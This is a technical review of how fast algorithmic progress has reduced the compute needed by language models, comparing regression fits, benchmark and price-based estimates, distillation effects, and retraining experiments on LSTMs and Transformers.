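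Anson Ho gives the third interval in Epoch AI's newsletter, where he estimates progress at threefold a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold. He says this interval is wider than the original because it uses updated data, and that a bug Parker Whitfill found in the code made little difference to the numbers. The interval corresponds to halving times of 2 to about 20 months. This is nearly the same as the NeurIPS interval, so the newsletter seems to describe the same widening and not a further one.

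None of these intervals accounts for every choice that Ho and colleagues made. One such choice was to measure data by the size of the training set, ignoring how many times a model went through it. When they counted every token processed, including repeats, the median halving time fell to 3.0 months. When they also assumed a single pass for papers that didn't report the number of passes, it fell to 1.7 months and was no longer statistically significant. They had good reasons to prefer their original measure, since some papers report hundreds of passes over the same text and repeated text teaches a model less each time. But the result depends on how training data is measured, and most papers describe their data use poorly.

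### One software level for each date

In the formula, software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory is assumed to have equally good methods and data at any given time. Ho calls this assumption "clearly false" in the newsletter. Random differences between laboratories would only add noise, but the estimates could be biased if laboratories with better methods systematically choose larger or smaller training runs.

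Whitfill works this out in his *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. He simplifies the formula by assuming that the model is very large and the irreducible loss is zero, so that only data and software matter. He then adds a term ε for how much better a laboratory uses its data than is typical for that date:

ln L = ln B − β ln D − β_year × t − βε

The rate of software progress is β_year/β. A researcher who can't observe ε has to leave it out of the regression. If laboratories with good methods also use more data, some of the benefit of their methods looks like a benefit of data. The estimate of β is then too high and the estimated rate of progress is too low. If laboratories with good methods use less data, the bias goes the other way.

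Firms with large datasets may also have good methods, but a firm with much better methods than its rivals could lead the market with a modest dataset and have little reason to collect more.

Whitfill simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns that these numbers depend heavily on how much quality varies between laboratories, which nobody has measured.

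Whitfill's suggestion that the published rate may be nine times too high is based instead on the gap between the regression's data exponent, about 0.04, and the experimental value, about 0.37. If the correction were right, the compute needed for a given result would fall by about 11% a year rather than two-thirds. In the newsletter, Ho calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

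The direction of the argument is sound, but selection bias can't explain the whole ninefold gap. The correction replaces the exponent β and leaves the time trend β_year unchanged. In Whitfill's equations, an error in one produces an error in the other, because the regression measures how fast loss fell as data and software improved together. Attributing more of that decline to data leaves less to attribute to software. With the preprint's values, raising β to 0.37 would make software progress negative if datasets grew by more than about 12% a year. They grew much faster than that, and it is hard to believe that methods got worse throughout the period.

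The two exponents also describe slightly different things. The 0.37 exponent applies to loss above the irreducible level. Ho and colleagues set the irreducible loss to zero, so their exponent describes the decline in the whole loss, which is proportionally slower. They also tried including an irreducible loss and got similar exponents, but the fitted irreducible loss was almost zero for WikiText-103, so this check is weak.

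The factor of nine is better evidence that the fitted exponent is unreliable than that progress was nine times slower. Ho still thinks progress of several-fold a year is likely, partly because other approaches also give high rates, including estimates of faster progress from later data. But most of these approaches also rely on published models, so selection could bias them too.

### Better use of parameters or of data

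In the revised Shapley table, nearly all the software gain comes from data efficiency, meaning newer models need less text to reach the same loss. Ho and colleagues omit parameter efficiency from the table because its share was almost always zero. One could take this as evidence that software progress came mainly from better data.

The fit is too unstable to support that conclusion, since it estimates only the combined rate with any precision. In the newsletter, Ho adds that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the estimated gain to parameter efficiency.

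Even a stable estimate of data efficiency wouldn't separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, because the formula can't distinguish cleaner text from an algorithm that learns more from the same text. Both reduce the amount of text a model needs.

### Gains that grow with scale

The formula multiplies N and D by factors that depend only on the date, so it assumes that all software progress helps by the same factor at every scale. Measuring progress by the extra compute that old methods need therefore gives the same result as measuring it by the compute that new methods save. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) lists the choice between these two measures among the difficulties of defining progress.

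Ho and colleagues also fitted formulas that allow for gains that depend on scale. One had separate exponents for Transformers and for other networks, and several had exponents that changed over time. None predicted clearly better than the formula they chose, and a formula in which progress came only from changing exponents did no better than one with no progress at all. They conclude that the exponents probably changed little.

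That test may have been too weak to find them. In the formula Ho and colleagues give, the exponents change in proportion to the logarithm of the calendar year, which rises by less than 0.1% between 2012 and 2023. If they coded it that way, only an enormous coefficient could produce a noticeable change, and regularization penalizes large coefficients. Their data also include few older networks trained with a lot of compute, the models that would best show a difference in scaling.

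Ho and colleagues warn that some innovations may stop helping as models grow, while recent ones may do little for small models. They say they have no compelling evidence that a very small model with every modern improvement could match a much larger one. In the later newsletter, Ho says that statistical estimates of this kind tend to assume that an innovation's benefit doesn't depend on scale.

Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues give strong reasons to take the warning seriously, since at small scale they can account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000-fold gain. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* adds that when gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is used as the reference. The 22,000-fold figure is then at best a rough description of progress for developers who kept increasing their compute. A developer with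 a fixed small budget would not have seen a gain that large.

### What this kind of fit can identify

There is fairly good evidence that something other than model size and dataset size improved. Formulas that left out software progress had about 30% more squared error on models excluded from the fit, and the two time trends had a positive sum in about 95% of the resampled datasets. The fit therefore usefully describes how loss, scale and dates varied together among published models.

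The size of the improvement is much less certain, because it depends on exponents that the data don't determine precisely and on how laboratories chose their training runs. Adding more models of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't remove the selection bias. The fit also can't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data, or give reliable rates over short periods. Its estimate for the Transformer assumes nearly the same gain at every scale.

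Whitfill suggests looking for an event that changed how much compute some laboratories used without affecting the quality of their methods. A delayed chip delivery might be an example, if it didn't also delay their research. He also suggests running experiments in which researchers assign the compute or the algorithms.

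## Newer estimates from capability scores and prices

Perplexity on Wikipedia articles is a poor guide to whether a model can solve a physics problem or repair a program. For models released since 2023, researchers have therefore mostly used benchmark scores to estimate how fast the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability is falling. They do this in two ways.

### Tracing the least compute that reaches a score

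In the simpler method, the researcher picks a score, lists the models that reached it, and keeps each one that used less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then fits a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time. The slope gives the yearly reduction in the compute needed to reach that score.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies this to models from 2023 to 2025. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI.) Scher took training compute from Epoch AI's estimates and capability from a composite benchmark score published by the firm Artificial Analysis. For each score threshold, he estimated how fast the compute needed to reach it fell. The median estimate is a 16-fold reduction a year, or a halving about every three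 months. A weighted average, using weights Scher chose by judgement, gives about 60-fold, or a halving every two months. Both figures are far above the threefold rate that Ho and colleagues found for pre-training up to 2023, but Scher's figures also include gains from post-training.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies the same method to its own capability scale as a check. It groups models into ten overlapping bands of capability, and the estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. One band gives 300-fold, but moving it up by 0.1 units, about two months of frontier progress, lowers the estimate to 10-fold.

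The estimates vary this much because each line is fitted to only a handful of models, sometimes just three. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and the two performed about equally well, but GPT-5 used around a fifth of the training compute. A line through these two points shows the compute requirement falling fivefold in a month, which compounds to an implausible 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, over a year. If the releases had been six months apart, the same two models would have given 25-fold a year. The fivefold gap more likely comes from a difference in training efficiency between the two companies than from a month of software progress, but the method counts it all as change over time.

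Such cases distort an average more than a median. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, one of Scher's thresholds gives an estimate of about 30,000-fold a year. Errors in the compute estimates also tend to exaggerate progress rather than cancel out, because the method keeps the models that used the least compute, and a model whose compute has been underestimated is more likely to be among them.

### Fitting compute, date and capability together

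The other method uses all the models at once. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first puts models and benchmarks on a common scale:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the S-shaped function from the image-classification formula. The fit covers 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and uses no information about dates or compute. A second equation then brings in training compute F_m:

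C_m = k × ln F_m + b_m

Here k is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds, and b_m is the quality of the model's software. The paper estimates k within three families of Meta's models (LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1), because the models in each family share a training recipe, and finds an average of 0.168. Using this average, it finds that software quality at the frontier rose by 0.297 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

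Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year. At face value, software accounts for a little over half of that rise and compute for the rest. But the paper's range for software is 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, or about a fifth to nine-tenths of the total.

Most of this uncertainty comes from k. LLaMA 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold yearly reduction, while LLaMA 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold reduction. The paper describes the LLaMA 3.1 result as more suspect but reports no strong reason to drop it. Estimating k from all models with known compute gives a higher k of 0.22 and a yearly reduction of only about 3-fold. That k is probably too high because it includes some of the benefit of newer software.

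Whitfill and colleagues used the same logic to get their residual of about 3.5-fold a year from METR's time horizon. They estimated the effect of compute from 30 data points and inferred many of the horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope for both of their model families fits fairly well, though the gains from compute seem to level off in the largest models. This may be because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the extra compute went only into more parameters. Adjusting for this improved the fit.

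The gap between 3.5-fold and 20-fold comes mainly from different estimates of how fast capability grew, since the studies nearly agree on the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone* includes a rough conversion from its scale to time horizons, in which one unit multiplies the horizon by about 40. With that conversion and LLaMA 3.1's k, a 1% increase in compute lengthens the horizon by 0.44%, close to the 0.454% that Whitfill and colleagues found. Progress on the *Rosetta Stone* scale is equivalent to the horizon growing 7.6-fold a year, while METR's seven-month doubling time gives 3.3-fold. Putting 7.6 into Whitfill and colleagues' formula, with compute growing fourfold a year, raises the residual from 3.4-fold to about 22-fold. Part of the difference may come from the periods covered, because METR's trend goes back to 2019 and progress on the *Rosetta Stone* scale roughly doubled in speed in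 early 2024.

The table gives each estimate as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls in a year.

| Source | Data and method | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Composite score, 2023–2025; least compute at each score | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted average) | 2 to 200 (80%), around a forecast of 20 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 38 benchmarks; k from three model families | 6 | 1 to 50 across families |
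| Same | Most efficient models instead of most capable | 9 | 3 to 40 across families |
| Same | Distilled models included | 5 | 2 to 40 across families |
| Same | k from all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 (95%) |
| Same | k from all models, most efficient models | 3.5 | 2.6 to 4.8 (95%) |
| Same | Least compute in each capability band | 10 | 2 to 400 across bands |
| Same | Regression on compute and date | 20 | 7 to 40 (95%) |
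| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizons, 2019–2025; effect of compute from two model families | 3.5 | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | Personal judgement, February 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Ho, who also led the work on *A Rosetta Stone*, intends his figure to cover all training compute, including post-training, and suggests that it could easily change. He also calculates a rate of 2-fold to 5-fold from the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b. He relies on agreement between approaches, which is weaker evidence than it looks because the studies in the table all use Epoch AI's compute estimates, and two of them use Llama 3.1 to estimate the effect of compute.

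### Catching up and moving the frontier

MIRI calls its estimate "catch-up" progress. Suppose one developer is the first to reach some level of capability, using 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a rival reaches it with 10^25. The catch-up gain is tenfold. The gain at the frontier would also be tenfold if the rival's methods, given 10^26 FLOP, matched what the first developer's methods could do with 10^27, but there is no evidence in the data that they would.

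Catching up is probably easier than getting there first. The rival knows the target can be reached and may know roughly how. The first developer may have used more compute than necessary. The rival may also have trained on the first developer's outputs, which helps much less once there is no better model to learn from.

The catch-up rate is the right one for predicting how soon many developers will be able to build a model that only one can build today, but it is probably too high for predicting how good the best models will become.

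### What prices add

Prices measure the cost of using a model, not of training it, but they are public even when a developer keeps its training compute secret. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. It calculates the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying its price by the number of tokens it used, because a model with cheap tokens can still be expensive if it writes long answers. It then regresses the logarithm of that cost on the date and the score.

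Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The table shows how many times cheaper a given score became each year, with 90% intervals. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, AIME tests competition mathematics, and SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems.

| Benchmark | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, after hardware |
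|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 (0.7–32.2) | – | – |

Prices can fall because sellers accept lower profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many firms can sell access to the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the chips. To remove the effect of cheaper chips, they multiplied the remaining reduction by 0.7, assuming that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. The result is a price reduction of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress in a broad sense.

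The hardware adjustment is slightly too large if performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, as its source's title states. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5-fold. The choice of models affects the result far more. With all open-weight models included, the hardware-adjusted figure for GPQA Diamond is 0.85, which means no progress. Gundlach and colleagues reply that many developers aim for things other than a cheap benchmark score, such as speed. That is reasonable, but it means the threefold figure describes the best offers on the market, not models in general.

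Similar threefold rates for running and training a model do not show that the two estimates agree. Gundlach and colleagues assume that a model's size is roughly proportional to the compute needed to run it and to the square root of the compute used to train it. On that assumption, if answers stay the same length, a model that needs a third as much compute to run would need about a ninth as much to train. The conversion is rough because developers often depart from this rule.

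Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline, using a price index built from 21,024 list prices and a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or a factor of about 1.7 a year. The prices of individual models barely changed, and the average price of models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from new models that offered more capability for similar money.

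Zhu's index covers the whole market, while Gundlach and colleagues follow the best offers. That difference can't fully explain the gap between their estimates, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data became only 1.6 to 2.3 times cheaper a year. Zhu's index also includes the first seven months of 2026, after Gundlach and colleagues' data end, and shows no clear fall in that period. Zhu couldn't establish a decline in the price per completed task either, but the evidence is thin, because Zhu applied token counts from mid-2026 to every earlier month and the data cover few of the cheapest models. Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing tasks has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but says the data can't be used to test it.

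In one of Zhu's checks, six of the benchmarks that link the capability scale together showed signs that test questions may have leaked into training data. Removing them left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But under one standard correction for measurement error, the estimated yearly fall in the logarithm of the price dropped from 0.75 to 0.35. This is a concern for every estimate that uses a capability scale, because the scale can rank models correctly and still misstate the distances between them. Both the price index and the joint fit in *A Rosetta Stone* depend on those distances.

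### The missing cost of the teacher

Many small, cheap models learn from larger ones, either by distillation or from synthetic data, which is training text that another model wrote. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, which makes the gain from software look larger, as Epoch AI notes.

The size of the gain from distillation depends on how much of the teacher's training compute is counted. If a student model matches its teacher after training with 3% as much compute, as DistilBERT nearly did, counting only the student's compute gives a 33-fold gain. Counting all of the teacher's compute as well gives no gain, since the total is 103% of the original. If the teacher's compute is divided equally among ten students, each student accounts for 13% of the original compute, and the gain is 7.7-fold. A developer who already has the teacher can reasonably ignore its compute,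 but an estimate of the compute needed to reach that capability from scratch has to include it.

Prices have the same problem, because the price of a small model doesn't have to cover the cost of training the larger model it was distilled from. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range, and they suggest distillation as one possible cause. In Zhu's index, prices fell most steeply when o3-mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano, GPT-5 mini and nano, and DeepSeek-R1 entered the market. Most of these are small models from OpenAI, which also had larger ones. If distillation were driving prices down, one would expect this pattern, but neither study tests that explanation.

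*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found about the same rate with distilled models (5-fold) as without them (6-fold). This is the best evidence against a dominant role for distillation, but the test is weak because developers often don't disclose distillation. Even OpenAI's o3, a frontier model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5. Distillation very likely explains some of the fast catch-up rates, but nobody has measured how much.

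### Algorithms, data and post-training in one number

None of these estimates separates better algorithms from better data or post-training. The joint fits estimate the effect of compute from families of models that share a recipe, and count any difference between recipes as software quality. The threefold rate from prices also includes more efficient software for running the models.

Ho doubts that algorithms alone could account for rates this high. At tenfold a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would imply a million-fold gain in efficiency, yet the two designs are not very different. In Epoch AI's newsletter, he suggests that better data and a few scale-dependent innovations explain the high rates. This is plausible, but the estimates can't confirm it.

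These estimates only partly account for post-training. It raises the scores, but developers rarely publish how much compute it took, so the estimates may count some of that compute as software progress. Tuning models to do well on popular benchmarks could also raise the scores. *A Rosetta Stone* found that models scored only slightly higher on benchmarks that developers advertise than on others. The difference was equivalent to two or three months of progress and was not statistically significant.

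Newer models also tend to use more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant, the rate of improvement on GPQA Diamond fell by about half among the models with the best combinations of price and score. On the mathematics and software tests, it fell by 15% to 20%.

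## Retraining experiments on architectures and optimizers

Researchers can change one part of the method and keep the text, tokenizer and test the same if they retrain models instead of relying on published scores and prices. Gundlach and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold software gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated.

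### One component at a time

They started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and trained it on 20 tokens of web text per parameter. In each experiment they replaced one component with an older one, tuned the learning rate, and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach.

| Change from old to new | Gain |
|---|---|
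| Normalization after each block to normalization before it | 1.87 |
| Stochastic gradient descent to AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal to rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU to SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| Older to newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

Normalization, such as LayerNorm or RMSNorm, rescales the numbers that pass through the network to keep training stable. Position encoding supplies the order of the tokens, which the Transformer's main calculation doesn't otherwise use. An activation function is the simple nonlinear step that follows a layer's multiplications. None of the changes to these components saved as much as half the compute.

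Gundlach and colleagues also built an early Transformer, close to the 2017 original, that combined the old normalization, position encoding, activation function and schedule. It needed 1.33 times the compute of the modern Transformer, while multiplying the separately measured gains predicts 3.55 times. Going from an LSTM to the modern Transformer gave a measured gain of 7.9 times, compared with a predicted 21.7. They compare the single replacements to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run far worse than in a Model T. Old parts work poorly with new ones they don't match, so swapping them in one at a time exaggerates the gain from each new part.

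Nearly all of the shortfall arises among the Transformer's own components, since the step from the LSTM to the early Transformer gives a gain of about 6 times in both calculations. The size of the shortfall is less certain than its existence. The combined figures come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to points from 10^16 FLOP upwards, but on those curves the modern Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10^15 FLOP, which is below that range. Individual training runs give 2.7 instead of 1.33 for the changes within the Transformer, and 5.9 instead of 7.9 for the whole path. With the figures from individual runs, multiplication would predict 7.8 for the whole path, and the measured gain would fall short of that by a quarter instead of almost two-thirds.

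### Three designs at many sizes

To test whether the gains depend on scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained all three designs at a range of sizes. The Transformers had between 1.6 and 29 million parameters and the LSTMs between 1.6 and 20.5 million. They tuned the learning rate separately for each design and fitted L = E + kC^(−a) to the best results at each level of compute, fixing the irreducible loss E at 1.9 in every fit.

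| Design | k | Exponent a |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 |
| Early Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 |

Let k₁ and a₁ describe an old method and k₂ and a₂ a new one. Setting the two losses equal gives the factor by which the old method must exceed the new method's compute C to match it:

g(C) = (k₁/k₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. The gain from the LSTM to the early Transformer grows roughly as C^0.33, so it about doubles with every tenfold increase in compute.

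Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from early to modern Transformers as constant because the two have similar exponents. If the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 is real, it would double that gain over seven orders of magnitude of compute, so they may slightly understate the effect of the later refinements. They also found little difference in exponent between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent, although training with stochastic gradient descent was less stable.

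### The extrapolation to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for 2023, which follows the general trend among notable models. This is far below the frontier, as GPT-3 had used about 24 times as much in 2020. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the early Transformer's curve gives a loss of about 2.71. The LSTM's curve reaches the same loss at about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 1,400 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues report a ratio of 1,309, and rounding of the exponents can explain the difference.

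Gundlach and colleagues divide the factor of 1,309 between two changes. The curve describes Transformers with a good balance between model size and training text, but developers supposedly followed Kaplan and colleagues' rule for this balance until Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues therefore credit a factor of 3.7 to this correction, called Chinchilla rebalancing, and a factor of 352 to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule. Everything else multiplies the gain by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360.

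| Change | Gain | Log share of 3,360 | Log share of 22,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% | 59% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% | 13% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% | 10% |
| Not accounted for | 6.5 | – | 19% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore make up 88% of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, but 72% of the gain they set out to explain. The 2.6 includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which a network contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. They took this factor from other studies because such networks are hard to train at small scale. The refinements they tested themselves contribute a factor of only about 1.3.

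These totals have changed between versions of the work. The abstract for ICML, the machine-learning conference where it appeared in 2026, gives Gundlach and colleagues' total as 6,930, about twice the 3,360 in the latest version. The shares have changed much less. In an earlier summary, their research group, MIT FutureTech, attributed 91% of the gain at 2 × 10^23 FLOP to the two scale-dependent changes.

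For small models trained with 10^16 FLOP, however, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring in a decade. Someone who trained small models throughout the period gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

### Why Chinchilla rebalancing gains more at scale

Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's differ in how fast model size N and training text D should grow with compute C. Under Kaplan's rule, N grows as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. The best split is closer to even under the Chinchilla scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, with N growing as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55. Gundlach and colleagues take this law as correct.

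With the best split, the loss terms for model size and for data both fall as C^(−0.15). With Kaplan's split, the model-size term falls faster, as C^(−0.25), but the data term falls only as C^(−0.076). The shortage of text soon dominates, and each increase in compute mostly enlarges a model that already has too little to learn from. At high compute, the factor wasted grows roughly as C^0.51, or more than threefold for every tenfold increase. Gundlach and colleagues' formula gives these values:

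| Compute (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0 |
| 10^21 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 7.3 |
| 10^24 | 18 |

Kaplan's rule was about right near 10^19 FLOP. The gain then rises with compute although the Transformer hasn't changed, so a method's gain can depend on scale even if the two designs scale equally well when each is trained properly.

The estimate is weaker as history because it assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that for many models nobody knows what rule the developers used. For GPT-3's compute, Kaplan's rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the same formula, OpenAI's split wasted a factor of about 3 in compute, while strictly following the rule would have wasted a factor of 11.

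The estimated gain from Chinchilla rebalancing also depends on how the rule is converted into a gain. For a model of about PaLM's size, the formula implies a gain of more than 20x, while Ho and colleagues' revised estimate is 1.6x, although both calculations compare the same two scaling laws. If 1.6x is closer to the truth, the rebalancing was a minor improvement and its 16% share in the table is too high.

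### Progress relative to what?

If a developer trains the same modern mixture-of-experts Transformer design every year and increases compute 4.1-fold each time, its gain over an LSTM grows by a factor of 4.1^0.33 a year, or about 59% with the rounded exponents. Gundlach and colleagues give 63%. Its gain over an ordinary dense Transformer, which uses all of its parameters for every token, stays at a factor of 2 because the exponents are the same, so progress by this measure is 0% a year.

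Both rates describe the same models correctly. The 63% rate measures how fast an LSTM would fall behind, not how much each year's design improves on the last.

This affects any forecast that extends a historical rate of software progress. A rate measured against an old baseline could continue for years after researchers had stopped finding improvements, if compute kept growing. It would drop to zero as soon as compute stopped growing. To estimate what next year's research will add, a developer needs the rate relative to the best current method, which Gundlach and colleagues' curves don't show.

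### How much weight the extrapolation can bear

The largest Transformer run used roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate lies about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The LSTM curve has to hold up to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about eight orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

Small errors in the exponents therefore change the total gain a lot. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction. If the curves keep their measured values at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient k stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this also shifts the curves away from the measured losses, so the narrower range is more informative. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case. This is fairly weak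 evidence that the finding is robust, because the analysis holds the gain from everything else near 2.6, so almost any large total will come mainly from those two changes.

The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001. The greater risk is that the LSTM's settings may not have been the best ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that one layer beat two at every size, and that removing dropout, a form of regularization common in older LSTMs, lowered a small model's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But they found very little literature on how to scale LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Following older practice, they also passed the LSTM's error signals back through only 32 tokens, although each training sequence had 128. Better settings could narrow the gap or change its slope.

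The networks were also small enough for the vocabulary table to distort the comparison. This table stores numbers for each of the tokenizer's 50,257 tokens. It holds about 94% of the parameters in the largest LSTM but less than half in the largest Transformer. Enlarging such an LSTM mostly enlarges its vocabulary table, so the fitted exponent may be a poor guide to how the rest of the network would scale. According to later studies that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because of small models and the way it treated the vocabulary table's parameters.

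Other evidence on slopes is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of speech models that also found steeper scaling for Transformers than for LSTMs, and other studies that found little change in exponents between architectures. The Transformer's advantage seems likely to grow with scale, since it rose from 7.9 to 29 within a narrow range of losses, but the figure of 352 is much less certain. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets, so better training text could account for some or all of the missing factor of 6.5.

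### Did researchers choose methods that suit large scale?

Cunningham and colleagues accept that progress has favoured large training runs, and even call the evidence conclusive, but they offer another explanation for it. In an appendix, they start from the usual assumption that capability equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They contrast it with an extreme alternative:

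capability = min(A, T) × T

Here better algorithms help only while A is less than T. If compute stopped growing, capability would level off at T², however good the algorithms became. Taken as a law of nature, this would imply that AI systems doing research on a fixed supply of chips could not improve themselves for long.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to grow. They had little reason to look for the best methods for a fixed budget, and with less compute they could not have tested compute-intensive methods. If compute became scarce for a long time, research might shift to methods that make better use of small runs. Economists call this kind of shift directed technical change.

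The argument weakens the inference from 2012 to 2023 to a period in which compute is fixed, though it doesn't change the accounting for those years. It would be stronger with examples. Academic groups have long worked with small budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested together gave less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Academics may also have preferred methods that large developers would adopt, or large gains at small scale may be hard to find. The experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because they include only inventions that the field went on to use.

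### Sorting inventions by their dependence on compute

Before these experiments, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* divided inventions into compute-dependent and compute-independent ones and estimated their gains from published results. It estimated gains of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, which it classed as compute-dependent, but only about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and LayerNorm, which it classed as compute-independent.

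The larger estimates rest on loose comparisons. The factor of 50 for the Transformer comes from a translation test against an ensemble of convolutional networks, which takes a lot of compute to train because it combines several models. The factor of 11 for mixture of experts comes from comparing the chip hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which differed in many other ways. Gundlach and colleagues surveyed studies with closer controls and estimated a factor of at most 2. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise their total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, so this disagreement alone accounts for more than half of the missing factor on a log scale.

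Sanderson and colleagues also trained networks of about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. Two of the methods they tested simplify attention, the calculation in which each token draws on earlier ones. Multi-query attention shares part of the work between parallel copies of this calculation, and sparse attention limits each token to some of the earlier ones.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
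|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| LayerNorm | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| LayerNorm, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The study cites the first two rows as support for its classification, since both methods harmed the smaller network but did almost no harm to the larger one. But the combined gain from the supposedly compute-independent methods also fell by almost half when the network doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the runs stopped long before the networks had finished learning. Some entries also look wrong. Both simplified forms of attention ended with a lower loss than the unmodified 110-million-parameter network, which should mean a gain of at least 1 by the study's definition.

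The combined gains in the last row are only about 5% lower than the product of the three separate gains, which is 3.65 for the smaller network and 1.92 for the larger. This is much closer to what multiplying the separate gains would give than Gundlach and colleagues' result. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they combined different components and used different tests. But it would be premature to apply one discount for overlap to all inventions.

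### New optimizers and tuned baselines

Optimizers are a good test of small, steady improvements because many groups have claimed to beat AdamW and others have checked their claims. AdamW sets each parameter's step size from the recent history of its gradient (the direction and rate at which changing the parameter would alter the loss). Its most prominent rival, Muon, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix. It averages recent gradients into a matrix M, which can be factored as UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ their strengths. Muon then uses approximately UVᵀ as the update, which gives all the directions equal strength so that a few large ones can't dominate. The related methods SOAP and Shampoo also work with whole matrices.
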